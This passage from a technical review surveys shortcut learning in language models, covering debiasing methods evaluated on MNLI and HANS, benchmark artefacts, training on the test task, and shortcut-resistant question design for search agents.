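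Liu and colleagues also tried changing the data. They doubled the training set by automatically swapping premises and hypotheses, substituting words or paraphrasing sentences. Swapping helped on stress tests and on tests of word meaning, and paraphrasing the hypotheses helped against syntactic and hypothesis-only patterns. These changes were easy to make and needed no bias-only model. Each helped with several tests, though none helped with all of them. Adding training data from other NLI datasets was another simple way to make a model more robust.

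Their comparison of the tests suggests why progress on one is a poor guide to progress on the others. They ran ten models three times each and calculated how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlated. HANS correlated more strongly with the tests of swapped sentences and misleading words than with the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. Tests named for the same bias can measure different things. Like HANS, one of those stress tests is supposed to target word overlap, but it does so by adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis.

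### Finding the shortcuts automatically

Researchers choose the biases in these experiments from a list that others have already published. *UNMASK* (2026) instead has language models search for them, and checks whether the trained model uses what they find. The procedure for MNLI has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences.
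2. A program runs every pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o edits examples to remove it without changing the right answer, and a different language model checks the result. If the main model's probability for the associated label reliably falls, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the model uses.
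4. The verified patterns serve as the basis for the repair.

In one of the edited pairs, the hypothesis contradicts a premise about temples in Nepal. In the original hypothesis, "neither" kind of temple may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The edited hypothesis still contradicts the premise, but without the listed words.

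GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Of those that passed the statistical checks, the researchers kept the ten that scored highest for the strength and frequency of their association with a label. Three were versions of word overlap, six involved negation or absolute words such as "never", and one compared the lengths of the sentences. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. When the edits removed an overlap of more than two words, the probability of entailment fell by an average of 15 points. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the strongest association with a label, but neither model met the threshold for relying on it. The researchers take this as a sign that models don't necessarily use a pattern just because it is associated with a label. The principle is sound, but this example is weak evidence for it, because the test had only 27 usable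 pairs and the average effect was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that met the threshold.

The best repair combined product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of pattern and label. The table gives averages over three training runs on MNLI. The last two rows cover tasks the models were not trained on. SST-2 involves judging whether a film review is positive, and AG News involves identifying the topic of a news story. The models chose answers based on the probability they assigned to "entailment".

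| Test | BERT, ordinary | BERT, repaired | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 80.1% | 80.0% | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| HANS, all pairs | 52.4% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| HANS, overlap, does not follow | 9.5% | 55.5% | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| HANS, subsequence, does not follow | 1.4% | 19.3% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| HANS, constituent, does not follow | 5.3% | 34.7% | 40.7% | 55.2% |
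| SST-2 | 81.2% | 81.4% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| AG News | 66.8% | 61.1% | 57.6% | 55.6% |

The repair raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points, to 65.0%. BERT gained about 31 points on the non-entailed half and lost about 6 on the entailed half, where its accuracy fell from 99% to about 93%. The 93% is inferred from the paper's table, using the overall score, the 36.5% average on the non-entailed half, and the fact that the six parts of HANS are equally large. It doesn't fit the paper's statement that accuracy on the entailed half stayed above 97% with nearly every method. Even so, BERT distinguished the two halves much better than before, and it lost far less accuracy on the entailed half than the product model of Clark and colleagues had.

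Outside HANS there was little sign of improvement. The unchanged SNLI score is hard to interpret because SNLI has many of the same artefacts as MNLI. A model that stops using them should lose some accuracy there, so a constant score might hide a small gain in ability or mean that little has changed. On ANLI, whose writers set out to fool models of this type, BERT trained with the plain product scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% on the three rounds, below the 33% that guessing would give.

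The differences on sentiment were within the noise. The repaired BERT scored nearly 6 points lower on news topics, although the score varied by 5 points or more between runs. *UNMASK* suggests that the discounted patterns were somewhat useful for tasks like these. Another repair, Just Train Twice, trains a model normally and then again with more weight on the examples it got wrong. It raised RoBERTa's news score by 9 points but lowered BERT's by nearly 13.

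The best repair for NLI was also not the best for detecting toxic comments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Comments that mention an identity, such as Muslim or black, are more often toxic in the data, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. The measure is accuracy on the worst of 16 groups of comments, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

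| Training method | BERT, worst group | RoBERTa, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product with extra weighting | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 71.8% | 72.1% |

Deep feature reweighting refits only the last layer of a trained model, on data balanced across the groups. It did best on toxicity. On NLI, it lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points and didn't improve its HANS score. The difference is probably because BERT's representation of a comment already separates toxic from harmless content, which a new last layer can use. The relation between two sentences is more complicated, and refitting the last layer can't add information that the earlier layers don't represent.

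Before any repair, RoBERTa scored 22 points higher than BERT on HANS but 3 points lower on the worst group of comments, so a model that resists one shortcut well can be more vulnerable to another.

The toxicity data also showed a trade-off between accuracy on harmless comments and accuracy on toxic ones. *UNMASK* compared its own patterns with simpler ways of finding shortcuts, using the same product of experts for each. With *UNMASK*'s patterns, BERT wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities but missed more toxic ones. Average accuracy across the 16 groups (harmless and toxic comments for each identity) was almost the same.

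The edited examples can also be used to directly measure how much a model relies on the patterns before and after a repair. On NLI, deep feature reweighting reduced the effect of removing the patterns by 62%, and the product reduced it by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. Yet deep feature reweighting did not improve results on HANS. Either it made BERT less confident overall, which would shrink every effect, or BERT stopped using the shortcuts but had nothing better to replace them with.

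### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

In most of these experiments, a repaired model did badly on a new test because it had never been good at it. The stricter whack-a-mole claim is that the repair itself makes the model rely more on another shortcut. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*, the 2023 study of image recognition by Zhiheng Li and colleagues, tested this with UrbanCars, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether a car is an urban or a country type. In the training pictures, urban cars usually appear against a city background and next to a city object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars usually appear in the countryside next to a country object such as a cow. The background and the object are therefore two separate shortcuts, and the researchers can change either one without changing the car.

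Unlike most text studies, this design measures whether weakening one shortcut strengthens another. The researchers compared accuracy on typical pictures with accuracy when only the background was unusual, when only the object was unusual, and when both were. A method that narrows the gap for backgrounds but widens it for objects, compared with ordinary training, has strengthened the object shortcut. Several existing methods did this, including some that used labels for one of the two shortcuts. This happens because the object still predicts the answer nearly as well when training penalises a model for using the background, and it is simpler to learn than the shape of a car.

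They found the same problem in ordinary photographs. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark, and adding a similar watermark to other pictures lowered the accuracy of nearly every model they tested. Some methods meant to reduce reliance on texture or background increased reliance on the watermark.

Their remedy, the last layer ensemble, keeps the repairs separate, as did the approach that worked best for Liu and colleagues. They alter training pictures in a different way for each shortcut, for instance by replacing the background or adding a watermark, and train a separate last layer on each kind of altered picture. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture contains, and its estimates set the weight of each layer. This reduced reliance on several shortcuts without increasing reliance on the others. But the method only works for shortcuts that somebody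 has already found and knows how to alter.

Not every repair behaves like this. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues discounted the hypothesis-only bias, the HANS score stayed within its normal variation. UrbanCars has two shortcuts of similar strength that point to the same answer in most pictures, so a model can easily replace one with the other. In MNLI, the clues in the hypothesis and the overlap between the sentences more often occur in different examples, so a model that loses one can't always rely on the other.

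### Are the gains real?

A repair can produce a good score on a test without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. The clearest example is VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about photographs, rearranged so that the usual answers differ between training and testing. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) criticised three common practices in research on VQA-CP.

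Most published methods used knowledge of how the test was made. A method can succeed without using the photograph, by reversing the training pattern and answering mostly "yes" where the usual training answer was "no". To show how well such shortcuts can score, Teney and colleagues tried deliberately crude methods, including one that generated answers at random. These beat the best published results on some types of question.

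Researchers had also used the test set to choose between versions of their models. When they reported accuracy on ordinary questions, they often retrained the model on a more balanced dataset first, so the figure came from a different model than the one that had scored well on VQA-CP. The 2020 study by Clark and colleagues avoided the retraining problem by holding out questions from the same training data.

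This trick works less well on HANS, because a model that reverses the overlap shortcut loses on the entailed pairs what it gains on the others. But HANS has no development set, so researchers who want to tune a method for it have to use the test items. In experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, debiased focal loss scored 69.3% on HANS with γ fixed at 2. When they tried five values and kept the one that did best on HANS, the score rose to 72.0%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. Tuning one setting on the test items therefore added 2.7 points on HANS, about the same as the gap between many competing methods.

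Even without tuning, the bias-only model for HANS contained information about the test, because three of its features were the three rules that HANS targets. This is legitimate if the aim is to remove a known shortcut, but it means that a high score on HANS is evidence about that shortcut and provides little evidence about shortcuts in general.

Chance variation between training runs is a bigger problem than tuning. The three runs of the plain product in *UNMASK* differed only in their random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. They scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on the non-entailed overlap pairs. Reporting only the best run would lead to a different conclusion about the method than reporting only the worst.

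Ordinary BERT's average HANS score also varies from study to study. It was 52.4% in *UNMASK*, 61.9% in the study by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and 63.8% in the one by Liu and colleagues. Differences in training, such as the number of passes through the data, probably explain some of this variation. The repaired BERT in *UNMASK* scored 65.0%, only about one point more than the unrepaired BERT of Liu and colleagues. A gain of 12.6 points over a weak starting model therefore can't be compared directly with a gain of 7 points over a stronger one.

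Some of the gain may not depend on identifying the right shortcut. *UNMASK* repeated its product of experts with a bias-only model that used only ten single words, chosen by their pointwise mutual information with the labels. Such a list can't represent word overlap, which depends on both sentences, but BERT's HANS score still rose to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for the full set of patterns. The word list apparently achieved about 70% of the improvement, though it had only one run, so the exact difference is unreliable. Utama and colleagues had already found that plain distillation, which doesn't model any bias, raised BERT's HANS score by 3 points. Training that makes BERT less confident may help on HANS whatever the bias-only model contains, and only a comparison with an irrelevant bias-only model could separate this effect from the benefit of identifying the right shortcut.

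### What remains inside the model

Discounting a bias changes which answers training rewards, but the model may still represent the bias internally. To test this, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a known bias from the internal representations of models before and after debiasing. They measured how easily the probe could extract this information, not just whether it succeeded, because a powerful enough probe can find traces of almost anything.

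Mendelson and Belinkov found that the more strongly training pushed a model away from a bias, the easier the bias was to extract from the model's representations. If debiasing had replaced the shortcut with better features, the bias should have become harder to extract.

This may be because, in a product of experts, the main model has to recognise an example with high word overlap to respond correctly when the bias-only model is too confident about it. So the result doesn't prove that the models still used the bias in their answers. It is compatible with the earlier finding by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues that the errors of their debiased models resembled those of the bias-only model less than before. But the result does count against the idea that a better score on HANS means that the model has learned better features. It also leaves a practical risk, because later training on new data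 could easily lead the model to start using a bias that it still represents clearly.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) argue that existing methods fail to improve a model's representations. They also say these methods are hard to tune, take a lot of compute to run and are specific to particular models.

Removing the bias from the representations has worked badly. In 2019, Belinkov and colleagues trained a sentence encoder so that a hypothesis-only classifier could not predict the label from its output. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy on the hard subset of SNLI from 68.9% to 66.3%, although that subset should have benefited most. They suggest that some of the features a hypothesis-only model uses are necessary for the task. For example, "not" in an SNLI hypothesis is a clue to the label, but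 it is also part of the sentence's meaning.

*UNMASK* tests a more recent version of the same idea, LEACE (2023), which calculates which directions in a model's representations carry a given feature and erases them. Erasing the verified patterns raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs about as much as the best product did, but lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs to 72% and its accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. On film reviews, erasing the listed patterns, which were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", lowered BERT's accuracy from 92% to 72%.

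## Do larger pre-trained models make these repairs unnecessary?

Researchers tested most of these repairs on BERT, and later models often do better on stress tests without any repair. In *UNMASK*, ordinary RoBERTa beat ordinary BERT on HANS by a wide margin, though it did slightly worse on toxic comments. If pre-training on more text keeps reducing models' reliance on shortcuts, researchers could skip the repairs and wait for the next model. Whether that would work depends on why the larger models do better.

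### A few hundred exceptions

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They also fine-tuned models on QQP, a dataset for detecting duplicate questions, and tested them on its stress test, PAWS. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. Each figure is the average of five training runs.

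| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, pre-training, size and extra text all helped, with no loss on MNLI. On PAWS they made little difference.

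Longer fine-tuning helped too. Accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, so a researcher who stops when MNLI accuracy levels off will miss the later gains on HANS.

Tu and colleagues' explanation is that MNLI already contains some pairs like those in HANS. They found 727 neutral or contradictory pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, about one in 540 training examples. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably by a stricter method.) On this account, pre-training helps a model learn more from the few examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer, rather than teaching it to ignore overlap.

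To test this, they sorted MNLI's neutral and contradictory pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They deleted the pairs with the most overlap, fine-tuned the models on the rest, and compared the results with deleting the same number of examples at random. Deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered accuracy on HANS for every model, while random deletion left it unchanged. With 6.4% of the training data deleted this way, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pre-training. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

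The result fits what happened when Reif and Schwartz removed MNLI's exceptions by other methods. The deleted 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than "a few hundred exceptions", so most of the deleted pairs had high word overlap without sharing every word. The models had probably learned from these partial exceptions as well.

The same account can explain PAWS. QQP contains only 247 pairs of questions that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. In one pair, the first question is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the second swaps "poor" and "rich". Such pairs are also hard to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each stress test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS the models improved slowly and struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 21 words compared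 with 9 in HANS.

Tu and colleagues also tried training on several related datasets at once, which doesn't require anyone to write exceptions. Adding NLI data to QQP raised BERT's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they deleted 228 exceptions from QQP, the score fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after deleting 228 random examples. The extra datasets helped BERT use QQP's exceptions but could not replace them. They conclude that these models don't extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data, so people still have to collect varied examples.

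### Newer models on the old tests

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did not share BERT's weakness on HANS. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored between 73.5% and 100% on six groups of pairs built around the three HANS rules. It scored 85.6% on ordinary NLI items but only 54.3% on a test involving negation. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the negation score to 58.3% but reduced the lowest of the six HANS scores to 61.3%.

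Smaller language models still resemble BERT in doing much worse on HANS pairs whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, scored 42.3% on these pairs and 98.9% on the others, or 70.6% overall. RoBERTa-large, with less than a twentieth of the parameters, had reached 77.1%. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison is rough, but size alone doesn't solve the problem.

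Changing a model's input can also reverse its default answer. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although that answer is correct for only half. When the input also included a graph of each sentence's meaning, the models answered "non-entailment" for about 87%.

These results don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do on HANS. A high score from one of them would be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and their training data may include it or many sentences like it.

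### Shortcuts in the prompt

Users often give a language model a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The model's parameters stay the same, so it can't learn a dataset's artefacts the way BERT did. But it may already have shortcuts from its earlier training, and it can pick up new ones from the examples. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind "instinctive" and the second "acquired".

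An instinctive shortcut may be a preference for the first or last option in a multiple-choice question, or for common words over rare ones. One study cited by the survey tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all the others, although the same procedure works for every shift.

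A model can learn a shortcut from an artefact in the worked examples. If every example that mentions a city is labelled negative and every example that mentions a country is labelled positive, the model may label a new text negative because it names a city.

According to Song and colleagues, several studies found larger models more prone to both kinds of shortcut. One explanation is that larger models are better at learning new rules from the examples in a prompt, including unintended ones. This is compatible with Tu and colleagues' results, because MNLI contains exceptions to the overlap rule and a better learner makes more use of them. If a prompt has only a few examples, it may contain no exceptions, and a better learner will then follow the artefact more closely.

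### Word patterns in newer benchmarks

The benchmarks themselves have not become free of artefacts either. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks used to test language models, on subjects such as law, metaphor and causal reasoning. For each one, they trained a simple classifier on part of the benchmark and tested it on the rest. Its features were counts of single words and word pairs, or general measures such as readability. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

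κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

When a question has two possible answers and chance accuracy is 50%, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and a kappa of 0.6 means 80%. The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. They exceeded 0.6 on two of those, a test about corporate lobbying and a test of spatial inference.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared language models' accuracy on the items the classifiers got right and on the rest, much as Gururangan and colleagues had done with easy and hard items. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the predictable items. The evidence was moderate, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09 after correction for the number of model families. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't consider it conclusive, partly because the predictable items may simply be easier.

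Another reason for caution is that the classifiers learned each benchmark's patterns from the benchmark itself, as BERT had learned MNLI's patterns from MNLI. A language model that has never trained on a benchmark can use such a pattern only if the pattern also occurs in the data it did train on.

### Rebalancing instruction data

Fine-tuning can still teach artefacts to a large model, so versions of the older repairs remain in use. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, automated one of them:

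1. Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of tasks, with 10,000 examples each from MNLI, QQP and three other datasets.
2. Use an existing automatic method to find features that this model associates with particular answers, such as negation words.
3. Calculate the smallest set of changes that would make each feature appear about equally often with each answer.
4. Have Llama rewrite those examples so that the feature changes and the answer does not. In a positive film review, for instance, "remembering" becomes "cannot forget", which adds a negation.
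5. Fine-tune the original Llama on the new data.

The aim is to reduce each feature's information gain to zero:

H(answer) − H(answer | feature) = 0

H is entropy, so the equation means that knowing the feature doesn't help predict the answer. Gardner and colleagues had proposed the same standard for single words. Here the standard applies only to the features found in step 2.

Sun and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the data Llama had rewritten. In the table, MRPC is a paraphrase test and TruthfulQA tests whether models give truthful answers.

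| Test | Llama, ordinary | Llama, repaired | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3% | 83.8% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| SNLI | 71.2% | 75.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| HANS | 69.4% | 72.3% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| QQP | 86.3% | 85.7% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| MRPC | 75.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| PAWS | 62.2% | 65.3% | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 44.7% | 52.8% | 24.1% | 27.3% |

Both models lost about half a point on MNLI and QQP, and gained between 1.5 and 4 points on the NLI and paraphrase tests that weren't in the training data. The gain on SNLI is surprising, because SNLI shares many of MNLI's artefacts. The rewriting may have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the training text more varied.

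The HANS scores also fit Tu and colleagues' account. A random sample of 10,000 MNLI examples would include fewer than 20 of the 727 exceptions, which may be why Llama, even after the repair, scored below RoBERTa-large trained on all of MNLI.

### Training on the test task

Developers of large models rarely add training sentences to fix one stress test, but many shape their training data with benchmarks in mind. They include instructions and question-answer pairs in pre-training, rewrite documents to look more like test questions, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

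*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to select test-like pre-training data for many benchmarks at once. The method scores a sample of web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples, trains a classifier to predict those scores for the whole collection, and uses the predictions to choose documents. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so the method mostly selects related text rather than copies of the tests.

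Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, asked how much such practices affect comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They separated models trained before November 2023 from newer ones and fitted this equation:

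accuracy = chance + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

C is the amount of pre-training computation, and c is the level at which models begin to beat chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead was small and not statistically significant.

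Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only some of the older models on the task data gave them a lead over the rest similar to that of the newer models. Fine-tuning both groups then removed it. The second experiment changed the format of HellaSwag and of ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions. Newer models had no apparent advantage in the original format, but they led when the same questions appeared as multiple-choice items in the style of MMLU. Memorised test items can't easily explain this, because only the format had changed.

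The lead may still reflect a real ability. If a newer model solves more mathematics problems because it has practised more of them, it is still better at solving them. But the experiment undermines the idea that newer models had become better at learning from the same amount of computation. It also doesn't test how far the practice transfers, which was the main question about BERT and HANS.

The method needs suitable training data for every benchmark, and such data is often unavailable. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they used to prepare the model. They therefore developed a method that needs only one labelled example. They first train the model on this example by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct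 answers. They then train it on the benchmark's own questions without the correct answers, rewarding each answer that matches the majority of the model's attempts.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, was an exception and kept its lead.

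Training on the test questions could have inflated the scores, so Wang and Heckel also trained on one half of a benchmark and tested on the other. The results for the two halves were nearly the same. This rules out memorising particular questions, but the models may still have learned something specific to that benchmark. The original 27-point gap came from comparing scores in different papers, which may have used different test procedures. These models are also small, so the result doesn't show that reasoning training gives little benefit to the largest ones.

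### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests raise the same problem with current models. In versions 1 and 2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. By early 2026, the best scores were about 98% on version 1 and 84.6% on version 2. Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with interactive environments in which an agent must discover the rules by acting. The best frontier model scored 0.5% at launch, although people can solve every environment, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

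Version 3 changed the task by requiring models to explore, remember what had happened and work out the goal. Failure there therefore doesn't prove that they had solved the grid puzzles by shortcuts, even though the pattern resembles the whack-a-mole problem.

The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% by September with the standard test software. This recovery is just as ambiguous, because it could come from practice on similar games or from a general improvement in planning and memory. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long records of past actions, so the score depends heavily on the tools around the model as well as on its training. Giving several models the same practice before comparing them on new environments would help separate these explanations, but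 outside researchers can't freely retrain the leading commercial models.

### Rewriting problems to remove familiar cues

Another way to test for recall is to keep a problem the same and change how it looks. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of programming problems in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*. One problem in each pair has a known fast algorithm, while the other is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. For example, it is easy to check whether a network can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points match, but the same problem with three colours is NP-complete.

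A language model rewrote each problem to remove textbook wording, for instance by placing it in a new setting or describing a structure without naming it. Four other models tried to solve each new version, and the rewriting stopped when all four failed or after ten rounds. Automatic checks rejected versions that changed the answer.

Sayeedi and colleagues then tested twelve models on the 2,114 resulting statements. The rewriting lowered accuracy by 29.6 points on problems with fast algorithms and by 19.5 points on NP-complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the twelve, still solved 94.4% of the rewritten problems with fast algorithms and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones.

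Lost recall can't explain all of the average drop. Some rewrites deliberately made an easy problem look hard or a hard one look easy, and the statements averaged 378 words. Like adversarial filtering, the procedure also kept making the problems harder for a particular group of models. People checked 480 statements and found that 20 had changed the task or introduced an error. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but if the unchecked statements had the same error rate, about 70 of them would also be faulty.

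### Removing shortcuts from agents' training tasks

These rewrites are used only to test models. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes shortcuts from the tasks used to train an agent to search the web. Each question gives several clues that together identify one answer. If one distinctive quotation leads straight to the answer, the agent can ignore everything else, including the extra clues and steps that developers often add to make such questions harder.

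Deng and colleagues express this as a lower limit on the number of searches. A set of clues P is "identifying" if only one answer satisfies all of them. For an agent that relies only on evidence it has found,

searches needed ≥ min over identifying sets P of max(M(P), d(P))

M(P) is the smallest number of searches that could verify the clues in P, ignoring whether the agent yet knows what to search for. The other term, d(P), is the length of the longest chain in which each search needs a result from the one before. Because the formula takes the minimum, adding clues to a question with the same answer can't raise this limit. It may lower it by creating an easier route. Deng and colleagues therefore address four sources of easy routes:

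| Source of the shortcut | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| One page confirms several clues | Take facts from different sources |
| One clue nearly identifies the answer | Choose clues that are vague on their own |
| The question contains names or numbers to search for | Replace "1863" with "the second half of the nineteenth century" |
| The model already knows the answer | Choose obscure subjects |

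A strong search agent then tries each question. If it finds the answer too easily, the question goes back for revision, much as in adversarial data collection. Revision fixed 70% of the questions with shortcuts.

The finished system scored 83.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information, up from 62.9% for its starting model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. But it had trained on successful searches by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that scores 84.4%, so part of the gain came from imitating a better agent. The scores before and after training both used a method for managing the agent's growing record of past searches. Without this method, training still raised scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points across three sizes of model.

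A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the questions better. Deng and colleagues made four training sets of 3,000 searches each, and the same teacher did all the searches. Three sets used questions from public datasets, and the fourth used the team's own questions.

| Training questions | Average number of searches | Round in which the answer first appeared | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|
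| Public datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 55.7% |
| Public datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 59.7% |
| Public datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 60.7% |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 63.9% |

At an equal number of searches, the new questions added 3.2 points. In the public data, the answer often appeared early and the agent spent much of its remaining effort on checks or detours. When Deng and colleagues instead removed their countermeasures in stages, the BrowseComp score fell from 61.9% to 58.1% and then to 54.9%. This effect is larger, but removing the countermeasures also made the questions much easier, so the drop combines the effects of weaker shortcut resistance and lower difficulty.

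BrowseComp resembles the training questions, since both require an agent to find an obscure answer from indirect clues. WideSearch differs more from them because it requires gathering a broad range of information. Without the special management of past searches, the finished system scored 74.1% on WideSearch, compared with 62.3% for the starting model. This is evidence of transfer, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing shortcuts from that of learning from a stronger teacher.
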